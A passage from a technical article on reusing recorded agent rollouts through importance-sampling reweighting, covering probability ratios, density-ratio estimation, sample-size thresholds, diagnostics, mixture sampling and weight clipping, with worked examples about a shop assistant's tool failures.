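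Computing these factors takes two log-probabilities per token, one under the old prompt and one under the new. The evaluator can save the first while the assistant is running. To get the second, the evaluator puts the new prompt in front of the recorded conversation and has the model score the recorded tokens, which requires no new tool calls or customer replies. This is straightforward if the evaluator has the model's weights. However, some commercial providers withhold log-probabilities, and an interface that returns them only for newly generated text supplies the denominator but not the numerator. If the provider hides the assistant's reasoning, the record also lacks some of the tokens the calculation needs.

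A change of temperature requires still more information. Temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. The rescaling depends on every token in the vocabulary, so the weight can't be computed exactly from the log-probabilities of only the chosen token and the few most likely alternatives.

Murphy suggests estimating an unknown decision rule from the records it produced. This is reasonable for an agent with a handful of possible actions, but much less so for one that writes free text. Liu and colleagues treat the agent that produced their records as unknown, because the records may come from several models, prompts and versions. They train a simulator of the environment and run the new agent in it, so they don't need weights.

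Even with exact log-probabilities, the weights may be useless. In *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026), a second language model took over software-repair runs partway through. When it took over at the 30% point, its first action differed from the recorded one in 74% to 77% of cases, compared with 6% or 35%, depending on the model, when the original model continued. Gonuguntla objects to reweighting because the ratios multiply over a long run and the original agent may give almost no probability to the text that the new one would write. This objection also applies to prompt edits, although most of them are probably smaller changes than replacing the model.

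### A different judgement of the same behaviour

The τ-bench grader can pass an assistant that processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm. Suppose the shop decides to count this as an error. The conversations don't change, so every weight is 1, and the evaluator only has to regrade the recorded runs, as long as they show whether the assistant asked.

A new business rule may belong in more than one row of the table. Suppose the shop stops accepting returns after 30 days. If only the grader applies the rule, regrading is enough. If the rule also goes into the policy document that the assistant reads, it changes the probability of the assistant's tokens. τ-bench enforces some rules inside the tools, where a new rule would change the tools' responses. The evaluator should list every place where the change takes effect before choosing a method.

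### Estimating a ratio from two samples

When nobody can write down a probability, it may still be possible to estimate the ratio from examples. Grover, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, train a classifier to tell two samples apart. For the shop, one sample could be requests from the test and the other requests from real customers. Let c be the classifier's estimated probability that a request came from a real customer. The weight is then

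w = (number of test requests / number of real requests) × c / (1 − c)

With samples of equal size, c = 0.5 gives a weight of 1 and c = 0.75 gives a weight of 3. The formula is exact only if c is the correct probability. Sorting the two samples accurately is not enough, because small errors in c change the weight a lot when c is near 1. For example, raising c from 0.99 to 0.995 roughly doubles the weight, from 99 to 199.

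The method needs examples from the target condition, so it saves money only if these are cheaper than rollouts. Customers' requests are usually cheaper, since the shop already has them in its inbox. A classifier for whole rollouts would need whole rollouts from deployment, and the evaluator could grade those and average the grades instead of reweighting.

For changed responses, the evaluator needs the ratio of two conditional probabilities. Suppose the real replies come from conversations with an older assistant that asked more questions. A single classifier would pick up the extra questions as well as any difference in how customers answer. In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) solve this with two classifiers, one that takes the situation, action and response as input and one that takes only the situation and action. Dividing the first classifier's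 odds by the second's gives the ratio for the response given the situation and action, whatever the sample sizes. If the odds that an example is from the target are 6 to 1 with the response and 2 to 1 without it, the response is three times as probable under the target. Katdare and colleagues also divide one estimated ratio by another, but fit each with a different objective.

Using estimated weights instead of exact ones adds error. Grover and colleagues found that their weights reduced the bias in quality scores for two image generators by an average of 23% and 13%, so most of the bias remained. Errors also multiply along a rollout. If each estimated response ratio is 5% too high, the weight after 20 responses is 2.65 times its correct value. Katdare and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of a single ratio that shrinks only as n^(−1/4) with n examples, so halving the bound takes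 16 times as much data. Their bound on the error in the agent's estimated performance also grows exponentially with the length of the run. The actual errors may be much smaller than these bounds, but the bounds do not rule out large errors on long runs.

Classifiers are least reliable when the two samples are easy to separate. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) illustrates this using two normal distributions with variance 1 and means m and −m. The log of their true ratio is a line with slope 2m. If m is 3 and each sample has 100 points, there is about a 76% chance that every point falls on its own side of zero. The classifier can then separate the samples perfectly, and unless the fit is constrained, its slope grows towards infinity instead of settling at 6. As it grows, the estimated weights of all the recorded points shrink towards zero.

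Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, find that classifiers typically work well when the average log-ratio under the target is below about 20 nats, and are often severely inaccurate above that. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, and 20 nats correspond to a factor of about 485 million.) This limit is rough. In the paper's one-dimensional demonstration, the average log-ratio works out to about 13 nats, but a one-parameter classifier was still far off with 10,000 samples, and reducing its error linearly required exponentially more samples.

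Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is to build a chain of intermediate datasets, estimate the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiply the ratios. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that each classifier in the chain learns from one pair of datasets but is then applied to data from outside that pair, and proposes training one classifier on all the datasets together. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed this mismatch, but it caused no problems in their experiments. The dispute matters less for reweighting than it seems, because when the two conditions are this far apart, a batch of ordinary size contains almost no useful rollouts, even if every weight is exact.

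A simple way to check whether the two samples overlap enough is to plot histograms of the estimated log-ratios for both. Extreme values in either direction are a sign that they overlap too little. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends these histograms for its own, newer estimator, which also performs poorly when the distributions do not overlap.

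### Events that the test could not produce

Some changes leave no usable ratio, because deployment includes situations that never occurred in the test. In the earlier example of a tool that never failed in the test, the plain weighted estimate was 1.4% and the true error rate was 7.4%. The missing 6 points are the errors from runs with a failed tool, which make up 30% of deployment runs and have an error rate of 20%. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that, for single decisions, the estimate is too low by the average outcome in the situations missing from the test, multiplied by the probability of those situations. This is a bias, so neither a larger batch nor a cap on large weights removes it.

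The effective sample size does not reveal the problem either. In this example all the weights are equal, so the 1,000 rollouts have an effective sample size of 1,000 after rescaling. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also warns that a high effective sample size does not guarantee coverage of the cases that matter under the target.

Sachdeva and colleagues study three ways of training a decision rule from such incomplete records, and each suggests an option for an evaluator. The evaluator can report results only for the part of deployment that the test covers, fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions, or consider only conditions for which the missing part is small. An evaluator who knows the size of the missing part can also calculate limits on the error rate without a model. With 30% missing, the true error rate must lie between 1.4% and 31.4%, apart from sampling error. That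 range is too wide to be useful here, but the range with 1% missing would often be narrow enough.

New tools and instructions cause the same failure. If the shop adds a tool for issuing vouchers, no recorded run can contain a successful call to it. Or suppose the new prompt tells the assistant to offer a voucher before every refund. A language model usually gives every token some probability, so the assistant could have made this offer under the old prompt, but if the offer had a probability of one in a billion, a batch of 1,000 runs will almost certainly not contain one. The evaluator needs fresh rollouts in both cases.

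Fixed rules leave similar gaps. If the assistant always refunds purchases under $50 and always refers larger ones to a manager, its records contain no refunds of $500 purchases. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) proposes an estimator for such records that relies on cases where the rule chose different actions in nearly identical situations. The estimator could help with purchases close to $50, but not with a $500 purchase.

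An agent that runs at temperature 0 is in principle such a rule, because it always picks the most probable token. If a new prompt changes even one of these tokens, the recorded run gets a weight of 0, and the run that would replace it could not have occurred in the test. In practice, temperature 0 is often not deterministic. When Gonuguntla had two models each continue their own runs at this setting, one departed from the record in 90% to 96% of cases and the other in about half. Reweighting cannot use this randomness, because it comes from the software and hardware that serve the model, and nobody has a formula for its probabilities. A batch intended for reuse across prompts should therefore be sampled at a temperature above 0.

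Deterministic tools have the same all-or-nothing effect. If every tool switches to a new data format, as in tests by Rabanser and colleagues, every recorded response becomes impossible and every run with a tool call gets weight 0. The new responses had probability 0 under the old format, so their ratio would be infinite.

The evaluator can reuse more of the recorded runs when a change affects only some tool calls. Suppose the return tool starts rejecting orders older than 30 days, with no change to the assistant's instructions, and 40 of the 1,000 recorded runs contain such a return. The other 960 runs have a weight of 1. The two conditions are identical up to the affected call, so about 4% of deployment runs would also reach it. The evaluator can keep the 960 runs and restart the other 40 from that call, with the new response. Together they are as good as 1,000 fresh rollouts from deployment.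 Restarting a run requires restoring the environment to its state just before the call. Gonuguntla did this for software tasks by repeating the recorded commands in a clean copy of the environment. In 707 of 708 restarts, the commands gave the same return codes as in the original run.

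## Theory: how many rollouts reweighting needs

A batch may be too small for reweighting to work even if an evaluator can compute every weight exactly. Suppose the agent in the earlier example calls its tool twenty times per run instead of once, and each call fails independently with probability 10% in the test and 30% in deployment.

As before, each failed call multiplies a run's weight by 3 and each working call multiplies it by 0.778, so the weight depends only on how many calls failed.

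| Failed calls in a run | Test runs per 1,000 | Deployment runs per 1,000 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 285 | 28 | 0.098 |
| 4 | 90 | 130 | 1.45 |
| 6 | 8.9 | 192 | 21.6 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 114 | 322 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 31 | 4,784 |
| 12 | 0.00005 | 3.9 | 71,169 |

A typical run has two failures in the test and six in deployment. The batch therefore has to contain enough runs with about six failures, even though such runs are unusual in the test.

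### A threshold from the average log weight

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. The divergence of the target from the sampling distribution is the average log weight of a rollout from the target:

D = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The KL divergence is zero if the two conditions are identical and positive otherwise. For one tool call, it is 0.3 × log 3 + 0.7 × log 0.778, or about 0.154 nats. For twenty independent calls, it is twenty times as large, about 3.1 nats.

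Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that reweighting needs about exp(D) rollouts, and that about this many are enough if the log weights of target rollouts stay close to their average. Here exp(D) is about 22. A run with six failures also has a weight of about 22, which means it is about 22 times rarer in the test than in deployment. More generally, if rollouts with weight w make up a share s of deployment, a batch of n test rollouts contains about n × s / w of them. When n is far below exp(D), the batch is missing most of what typically happens in deployment.

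The theorem has two halves. If n = exp(D + t) and the outcome lies between 0 and 1, the average absolute error of the estimate is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2 √P(log w > D + t/2)

where P is the probability for a rollout from the target. If instead n = exp(D − t), the average weight in the batch, which should be 1, has only a small chance of coming close to 1. That chance is at most

e^(−t/2) + P(log w ≤ D − t/2) / (1 − δ)

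for reaching 1 − δ or more.

Because t is in the exponent, the cut-off between failure and success is on a logarithmic scale. If the log weights of target rollouts typically vary by s nats around D, the change happens roughly between exp(D − s) and exp(D + s) rollouts. In the twenty-call example, s is about 2.8, so this range runs from 1 rollout to about 340, and the figure of 22 is only a rough guide. D grows in proportion to the number of calls, but s grows only with the square root of that number, so with more calls D becomes a better guide to the order of magnitude of the number of rollouts needed.

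The bounds are also loose. For 1,000 rollouts of the twenty-call agent, the first formula only bounds the average error by a number above 1, which is no use for an error rate, since error rates lie between 0 and 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to get the best possible error bounds.

### Which outcome the evaluator wants

The lower limit on the batch size applies to the worst possible outcome function. For the plain weighted estimate, this is an outcome that always equals 1, because the estimate is then the average weight. A self-normalised estimate always gets that outcome right, so for this estimate Chatterjee and Diaconis use an outcome that equals 1 for rollouts with low weights and 0 for the rest. A small batch usually contains only low-weight rollouts, so the estimate is 1 even if hardly any rollout from the target would score 1.

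An evaluator estimating the probability of an event often cares about the relative error. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the threshold then depends on how far the distribution of target rollouts in which the event happens diverges from the sampling distribution. Suppose the agent recovers from up to seven failed calls but always makes an error if eight or more fail. Its error rate in deployment is 22.8%, and the threshold for estimating it from test runs is about 4,200 rollouts instead of 22. With direct evaluation, about one run in four or five would show the error.

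### Why the mean squared weight gives a larger number

The effective sample size depends on a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence, Σ p(x)² / q(x) − 1. The mean squared weight equals one plus this divergence. For independent calls the mean squared weights multiply, so twenty calls give 1.444²⁰, or about 1,560. The effective sample size of 1,000 test rollouts therefore falls from 692 with one call to about 0.64 with twenty.

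The mean squared weight is at least exp(D). The average of the squared weight over the sampling distribution equals the average of the weight over the target, since Σ q(x) w(x)² = Σ p(x) w(x). D is the average of the logarithm of the weight over the target, and the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, uses this inequality to compare the two criteria.

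In the twenty-call example, runs with twelve or more failures account for about two-thirds of the mean squared weight, though they make up only 0.5% of deployment runs and about one test run in 17 million. Leaving them out could change the true error rate by at most half a percentage point, but their large weights greatly increase the variance. They have little effect on D because it uses the logarithm of the weight, which is only about 11 nats for a weight of 71,169.

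A batch much smaller than exp(D) will fail for at least some outcomes. Above exp(D), the guaranteed error falls, but slowly. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chatterjee and Diaconis's bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so ten times as many rollouts reduce it by a factor of 1.8. The mean squared weight gives a definite precision that improves at the usual rate of n^(−1/2), so ten times as many rollouts reduce the error by a factor of 3.2. To match 100 fresh rollouts by this criterion, the evaluator would need about 156,000 test rollouts.

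The gap between exp(D) and the mean squared weight has no upper limit. Li and colleagues give an example in which the target and sampling distributions are normal with the same mean, but the target has variance 1 and the sampling distribution has variance 1/2. They look at the part of the target above a threshold, but the mean squared weight is also infinite for the whole distribution, even though D is only 0.15 nats and exp(D) is about 1.2. The sampling distribution produces extreme values too rarely, so their weights grow without limit.

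Sanz-Alonso argues that a small mean squared error is sufficient for reweighting to succeed but not necessary, because the error can be small with overwhelming probability even when its mean square is infinite. In line with this, his lower limit on batch size, based on the chi-squared divergence, shows that a smaller batch is likely to misestimate either the average weight or the target average of the weight itself. An error rate is easier to estimate, because no single run can score more than 1.

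The variance still matters for reporting a margin of error. If it is infinite, the usual standard error is not meaningful, however often the estimate is close to the true value. An evaluator can use exp(D) to rule out conditions that are too far away, and should then use the mean squared weight, or better, the variance of the weighted outcome, to decide whether the batch gives a precise enough estimate.

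The two criteria sometimes nearly agree. Li and colleagues study a standard method for rare events, which moves the centre of a normal sampling distribution to the most likely point where the event happens. As the event becomes rarer, the required number of samples grows at the same rate under both criteria. The number from D is at most 2/e, or about 74%, of the number that the variance criterion gives for a relative error of 100%.

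### Growth with the length of a run

The weight is a product of ratios, so its logarithm is a sum, and D is the sum of each step's average log ratio under the target. This holds even if the steps depend on one another. If each of T steps adds d nats on average, then D = T × d and the threshold is exp(T × d), which grows exponentially with T.

| Tool calls per run | D in nats | exp(D) | Mean squared weight |
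|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 2.2 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 40 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 22 | 1,560 |
| 40 | 6.1 | 467 | 2.4 million |

Chatterjee and Diaconis work through the same kind of example using binomial distributions. The number of rollouts required under both criteria grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the variance-based criterion has the larger exponent, so the gap between them keeps widening.

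Text has many more steps. Suppose a new system prompt changes the assistant's wording slightly, so that the tokens it writes under the new prompt are typically about 2% more probable than they would be under the old one. The average log ratio is then 0.02 nats per token. This figure is assumed, but experiments with language models, discussed later, measured real log ratios. Over 500 tokens, D is 10 nats and the threshold is about 22,000 rollouts. If the evaluator would otherwise run 1,000 fresh rollouts per condition, a batch of 22,000 saves rollouts only if it serves more than 22 conditions.

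Even 22,000 rollouts may not give a precise estimate. If the 500 small log ratios add up to a roughly normal distribution with mean D, its variance must be about 2D for the weights to average one. The mean squared weight is then exp(2D), or about 485 million. The log weights have a standard deviation of about 4.5 nats, so the cut-off lies between about 250 and 1.9 million rollouts.

A long run does not always need a large batch. Sanz-Alonso stresses that the distance between the two distributions matters, not the number of dimensions, although the distance tends to grow as dimensions are added. In the barrier-option test, for example, only the first of 188 simulated steps affected the weight. If a new prompt affects only 10 of the 500 tokens, and each of those adds 0.02 nats to D, then D is 0.2 and exp(D) is about 1.2.

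The outcome may also depend on only a few steps. Suppose the first of the twenty tool calls determines whether the agent makes an error. The ratios for the later calls average one whatever happened before them, so leaving them out introduces no bias, and it lowers the mean squared weight from 1,560 to 1.444. Leaving out ratios for earlier steps can also shorten the product, but it is safe only under further conditions. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (Bossens and Thomas, 2022) gives a variance bound whose exponent depends on the steps that remain in the weight, rather than on the whole run.

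### Estimates that look stable and are wrong

For the agent that makes an error only when eight or more calls fail, a batch of 1,000 test rollouts has a 66% chance of containing no run with that many failures. In that case, the estimated error rate and its estimated standard error are both 0%, while the true rate in deployment is 22.8%. If the batch contains one run with eight failures, the self-normalised estimate is about 29%.

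The plain weighted estimate is right on average because a few batches give very high estimates that offset the many that are too low. An evaluator has only one batch, and its estimate will usually be too low. As the evaluator adds rollouts, the estimate may stay steady for a long time before a rare rollout with a large weight changes it.

Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, analyse what the estimate converges to when the sample is too small. They consider an event that depends on the average of many random steps, and let the sample grow exponentially with the number of steps, but too slowly for the estimate to be right. The estimate then converges to the probability of only the part of the event that the sample can reach. Its sample variance can look well behaved at this stage because the huge weights have yet to appear. An evaluator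 who stops sampling when the relative variance falls below a set level may therefore stop while the estimate is still wrong.

Chatterjee and Diaconis demonstrate this with 100 coin flips. They sample from a fair coin and reweight to a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, to estimate the average weight, which they know is 1. As they increase the sample to a million, the estimated standard deviation stays fairly small, giving a false impression of accuracy. They also prove that for any tolerance there is a single batch size at which the estimated variance is very probably below the tolerance, whatever the two distributions are. Since a correct estimate can require an arbitrarily large batch, a small estimated variance cannot be a reliable test of convergence in general. The proof shows a flaw in principle but has no direct use in practice, because its batch size for a tolerance of 0.1 is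 about 10³⁰³.

Jarzynski's *Rare events and the convergence of exponentially averaged work values* illustrates the missing runs with a piston pulled very quickly out of a box of gas. In a typical run, hardly any particles hit the piston. But the exponential average that physicists use to calculate the change in free energy depends mostly on runs in which half the particles happen to start out moving very fast toward the piston. Such a run looks like a typical compression played backwards. Likewise, the test rollouts that matter most to an agent's reweighted estimate look like typical deployment rollouts.

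### What the effective sample size can diagnose

An evaluator who knows all the probabilities can calculate the mean squared weight exactly, but evaluators often estimate it from the batch. A typical batch of 1,000 rollouts of the twenty-call agent contains two runs with seven failures and none with more. The effective sample size is 31 when computed from that batch's weights, but 0.64 when computed from the true mean squared weight. Although 31 out of 1,000 is low enough to cause concern, it still implies that the batch is as good as 31 fresh rollouts. About seven of those would contain the error, which never occurs in the batch.

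One problem with the computed effective sample size is that it always lies between 1 and the batch size. Elvira and colleagues object that it is at least 1 even if the variance is infinite and the true value is 0. It also doesn't measure how varied the rollouts are. According to *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (Mousavi and Elvira, 2026), a large value means only that the observed weights are not strongly concentrated.

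Reweighting is most dangerous when a single event is rare in testing but common in deployment. Suppose a tool is down for the whole run in one test run in 10,000 and in 30% of deployment runs, and works throughout the rest. A batch of 1,000 test runs has a 90% chance of containing no outage. In that case, every weight is 0.70 and the effective sample size is the maximum of 1,000, as it was for the tool that never failed in the test. If the batch contains one outage, that run has a weight of 3,000 and the effective sample size drops to 1.5.

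D is also misleading in this example. It is 2.2 nats, so exp(D) is about 9, but the batch needs well over 3,000 rollouts before outages have a reasonable share of the total. The log weights vary by 3.8 nats, which is more than D, so the condition that made exp(D) a good guide does not hold.

Estimating the divergence from recorded weights has similar limits. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) studies an estimate that uses only the rescaled weights. This estimate cannot exceed log n, so 1,000 rollouts cannot give a value above 6.9 nats, even if the true divergence is 10. The paper proves that the estimate's average exceeds the true divergence by less than log 2, or 0.69 nats. The estimate is therefore unlikely to be much too high, but it may be far too low. In the typical batch from the twenty-call agent, the estimate is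 2.2 nats and the true divergence is 3.1.

Very large simulations can also miss the weights that matter. Sanz-Alonso gives an example that reweights from a standard normal distribution to one centred 3.5 standard deviations away. He estimated the chi-squared divergence from 100 million draws and reported a necessary sample size of about 10,000, but the exact formula gives about 173,000. His estimate was probably too low because most of the mean squared weight comes from draws near 7, and a standard normal variable exceeds 7 about once in 780 billion draws.

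### Better checks

An evaluator who sets the fault rates can calculate D and the mean squared weight before running any rollouts, which avoids the problem of missing runs. If the probabilities are too complicated to do this, several checks on the batch can help, but none is sufficient alone.

*Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) combines the earlier check, that the average weight is close to 1, with the effective sample size and confidence intervals. The average weight would reveal the missing outages, but it is a weaker check when the weights vary a lot. In the typical twenty-call batch, the average weight is 0.78 with an estimated standard error of 0.14, which is not clearly different from 1. The check also requires exact weights, because the correct average is unknown if the evaluator knows the weights only up to a constant factor.

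Chatterjee and Diaconis propose checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated batches. If this share is below a small threshold, such as 1%, the batch is probably large enough. In the typical twenty-call batch, the largest weight is 11% of the total, so the batch fails this test. The test also detected the problem in their coin example. However, they give a counterexample, much like the tool outage, in which all the observed weights are equal and the most important case never appears.

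*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* fits a curve to the largest weights and estimates a number k that describes how quickly large weights become rare. The weights have finite variance if k is below 0.5, but the reweighted estimate and its standard error are unreliable at practical batch sizes if k is above 0.7. The evaluator can also fit the curve to the weights multiplied by the outcomes, to check whether the average outcome can be estimated reliably. The fit uses only weights from the batch, so it cannot detect an outage that never occurred in those rollouts.

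The most direct way to find missing cases is to make a few fresh rollouts under the target condition and compute their weights. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) justifies this check by proving that the average weight converges to its correct value of 1 if and only if the weight of a rollout drawn from the target, divided by n, tends to zero. This condition closes the gap that Chatterjee and Diaconis left around exp(D), because it depends on the whole distribution of the weights instead of the average of their logarithms. For the probability of an event, the evaluator uses only the target rollouts in which the event happens, and divides their weights by the event's probability as well as by n.

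The theorem is about limits and sets no threshold for a single batch. But w / n is how much one rollout with weight w would add to the average weight. If the evaluator wants no single rollout to count for more than about 1% of the total, nearly all the fresh rollouts should have weights below n / 100. In the outage example, 30% of the fresh rollouts would have a weight of 3,000, so one such rollout would have three times the total weight that a batch of 1,000 should have.

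Twenty fresh rollouts have a 99.9% chance of including at least one outage. They have only a 64% chance of including a case that makes up 5% of deployment, but missing such a case can change an error rate by at most 5 percentage points. If only the fault rates change and the number of tool calls is fixed, the evaluator can draw the faults from a random number generator and compute their weights without running the agent. If the prompt changes, the evaluator has to run the agent, because the weights depend on what it writes. The outcomes of those runs also give a direct estimate, from a small sample, to compare with the reweighted one.

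## Theory: choosing what to sample and keeping the weights under control

An evaluator can prevent extreme weights by choosing what to sample before running the batch. The 1,000 rollouts of the twenty-call agent were almost useless for estimating outcomes at a 30% failure rate because they all came from tests with a 10% rate. If the evaluator instead runs 500 rollouts at each rate and computes the weights for the combined batch, that batch is equivalent to about 607 fresh rollouts under either condition. It also contains more than 100 runs with eight or more failed calls, while the original batch probably had none.

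### Drawing from every condition

Suppose there are K conditions, with rollout probabilities p₁ to p_K, and the evaluator draws an equal share of the batch from each. In mixture sampling, the denominator of every weight is the probability under the blend,

q(x) = [p₁(x) + … + p_K(x)] / K

whichever condition produced the rollout. Two lines then limit the weights for any condition i:

wᵢ(x) = pᵢ(x) / q(x) ≤ K, because q(x) is at least pᵢ(x) / K

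Σ q(x) wᵢ(x)² ≤ K × Σ q(x) wᵢ(x) = K, because the weights average one

By the usual approximation, a pooled batch of N rollouts is therefore equivalent to at least N / K fresh rollouts from each condition. Separate batches of equal size, with the same total, would provide exactly N / K rollouts per condition, so pooling never does worse. Pooling gains nothing if no rollout is possible under more than one condition, because each rollout then has a weight of K for its own condition and 0 for the others.

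Most cases lie in between. Suppose the agent calls its tool once per run, and the six failure rates range from 0% to 50%. In an equal blend, the tool fails in 25% of runs, and the largest mean squared weight is 1.33, far below the limit of 6. A pooled batch of 1,000 rollouts is then worth at least 750 fresh rollouts in each condition, whereas splitting the 1,000 into separate batches would give each condition about 167. With twenty calls per run, the conditions overlap much less. The mean squared weight for the tool that never fails rises to 5.3, and the pooled batch is worth only 189 fresh rollouts in that condition.

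*Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) proved a version of this bound that takes outcomes into account. If the target condition supplies a share λ of the batch, the large-batch variance of the self-normalised estimate is at most 1/λ times the variance from the same number of fresh rollouts under that condition. In one of the paper's examples, a sampling distribution designed to estimate a 1% tail probability reduced the variance of that estimate by a factor of 37 but increased the variance of the estimated mean by a factor of 1,433. When half the sample came from the original distribution, the self-normalised estimate's mean squared error was about one-fifteenth that of ordinary sampling for the tail probability, and only 28% larger for the mean.

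The plain weighted estimate has a weaker guarantee. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, give the bound

(σ² + (1 − λ) μ²) / λ

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the outcome under the target. With 20 conditions and a pass rate of 90%, this is almost ten times Hesterberg's bound, because μ² is much larger than σ². If the evaluator counts errors instead of passes, μ is 10% and the two bounds differ by only about a tenth. It also helps to fix the number of rollouts from each condition instead of drawing the condition at random, which He and Owen show can never increase the variance.

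When old records come from several sources, evaluators can divide each rollout's probability under the target by its probability under the blend of all the sources. *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) proves that this never gives a higher variance than dividing by the probability under the rollout's own source. In the paper's small example, one record comes from a decision rule that resembles the target and one from a rule that does not. Dividing by each record's own source gives a variance of 64.27, and dropping the dissimilar record reduces it to 4.27.

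The blend lowers the variance to about 12.4 in this example, so discarding the record would still be better. Most of this variance arises because the outcomes average 8.2 and the total weight varies from batch to batch. Self-normalising removes that part. In large batches with the same proportions, the self-normalised pooled estimate has about half the variance of the plain estimate from the similar rule alone.

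He and Owen give a more general solution. For each sampling condition j, the average of pⱼ(x) / q(x) over the batch should be 1. They regress the weighted outcomes on these ratios and correct the estimate for any deviation from 1. With the best coefficients, the variance is no higher than with only the rollouts from any single condition. *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (Huh and Seo, 2026) derives the best correction of this kind for single decisions. This correction requires estimating K² + K averages, which is manageable for 20 conditions. It generally improved on earlier rules in the paper's experiments.

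Equal shares are a cautious default, but He and Owen point out that they waste samples when only a few of many components are useful. An evaluator who can compute the mean squared weights in advance can use Feng and Song's linear program to choose better shares.

### When a shared batch costs less

Suppose the evaluator wants each of K estimates to be as precise as one from n fresh rollouts. Let g be the cost of generating a rollout, s the cost of grading it, and ℓ the cost of computing its probability under one condition. If the worst mean squared weight is M, the shared batch needs M × n rollouts, and the total costs are

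separate batches: K n (g + s)

shared batch: M n (g + s) + M n K ℓ

The shared batch is cheaper when

ℓ / (g + s) < 1/M − 1/K

For 20 conditions and a worst value of 3, the right-hand side is 0.283, so reuse saves money if computing one probability costs less than 28% of generating and grading a rollout. With n = 1,000, the evaluator needs 3,000 rollouts and 60,000 probability calculations instead of 20,000 rollouts. The table shows the total costs for some assumed prices.

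| Situation | Generating | Grading | One probability | Separate batches | Shared batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short replies, expert graders | $0.10 | $50 | $0.05 | $1,002,000 | $153,300 |
| Long runs, automatic grading, new fault rates | $2 | $0 | $0 | $40,000 | $6,000 |
| Long runs, automatic grading, new prompts | $2 | $0 | $0.20 | $40,000 | $18,000 |
| The same, with costlier probabilities | $2 | $0 | $0.60 | $40,000 | $42,000 |

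When grading is expensive and generation is cheap, computing the probabilities adds little to the total cost, and the evaluator can also draw ungraded rollouts from each condition to check the weights. When generation is expensive and grading is cheap, the cost of computing the probabilities matters more, and it depends on what has changed. If only the fault rates are new, the evaluator just has to count the failed calls. If the prompt is new, the model has to reread every recorded conversation under each of the 20 prompts.

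*Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling* (2019) notes that a blended denominator lowers variance but requires more probability calculations. These calculations are extra work when the evaluator has many sampling conditions and one target. Here every sampling condition is also a target, so the evaluator needs all K probabilities anyway.

One distant condition can make the whole batch larger, because M is the largest mean squared weight across the conditions. If 19 of the conditions need a mean squared weight of only 1.5 and the other needs 3, the evaluator can run 1,500 shared rollouts for the 19 and 1,000 fresh ones for the other, for a total of 2,500 instead of 3,000.

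### Clipping the largest weights

Evaluators who inherit a batch cannot choose what it contains, but they can limit the damage from large weights. Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, replaces every weight above a threshold τ with τ itself:

w′(x) = min(w(x), τ)

The variance of the estimate is then at most τ / n times the average squared outcome under the target. The price is a bias. For outcomes that are never negative, the estimate is too low on average by

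Σ f(x) [p(x) − τ q(x)], summed over the rollouts with w(x) > τ

Ionides recommends τ = √n as a general choice. The error then shrinks to zero as the batch grows, even if the unclipped estimate has infinite variance.

For 1,000 test rollouts of the twenty-call agent, τ is about 32, so clipping affects runs with seven or more failed calls. If 20% of runs end in an error regardless of how many calls fail, the plain estimate has a standard error of 56 percentage points. The clipped estimate averages 13.7% with a standard error of 3.9 points, so it is typically off by about 7 points, which is much better than the plain estimate but still not good. If the agent instead makes an error only when eight or more calls fail, the clipped estimate averages 1.3%, while the true rate is 22.8%.

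The evaluator can estimate how much weight clipping removes on average. *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (2019) uses the fact that, for outcomes between 0 and 1, the bias from clipping is at most this average reduction. Unclipped weights average one, so the reduction is 1 minus the expected clipped weight, or 0.32 for the twenty-call agent. Because no clipped weight can exceed 32, a batch of 1,000 rollouts estimates the reduction with a standard error of only about 0.09, and the average clipped weight is a much steadier check than the average raw weight.

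Ionides also proposes choosing τ from the data by estimating the bias and variance for each possible threshold and picking the threshold with the lowest estimated mean squared error. This worked about as well as √n in his examples, but it cannot detect bias from runs that never occurred in the batch.

Clipping needs only one weight per rollout, so it works the same way when every conversation is unique, but it can remove much of the target distribution. For the earlier prompt edit, which added 0.02 nats per token over 500 tokens, the average clipped weight in a batch of 1,000 would be about 0.11. The estimate would therefore leave out about 89% of deployment, and its bias could be up to 89 percentage points.

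### Dropping factors after the outcome is settled

A rollout's full weight includes steps that come after part of the score is already settled. Per-decision weights leave those steps out. In the notation of Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, with no discount for later steps, the estimate from one rollout is

Σₜ (ρ₁ × … × ρₜ) rₜ

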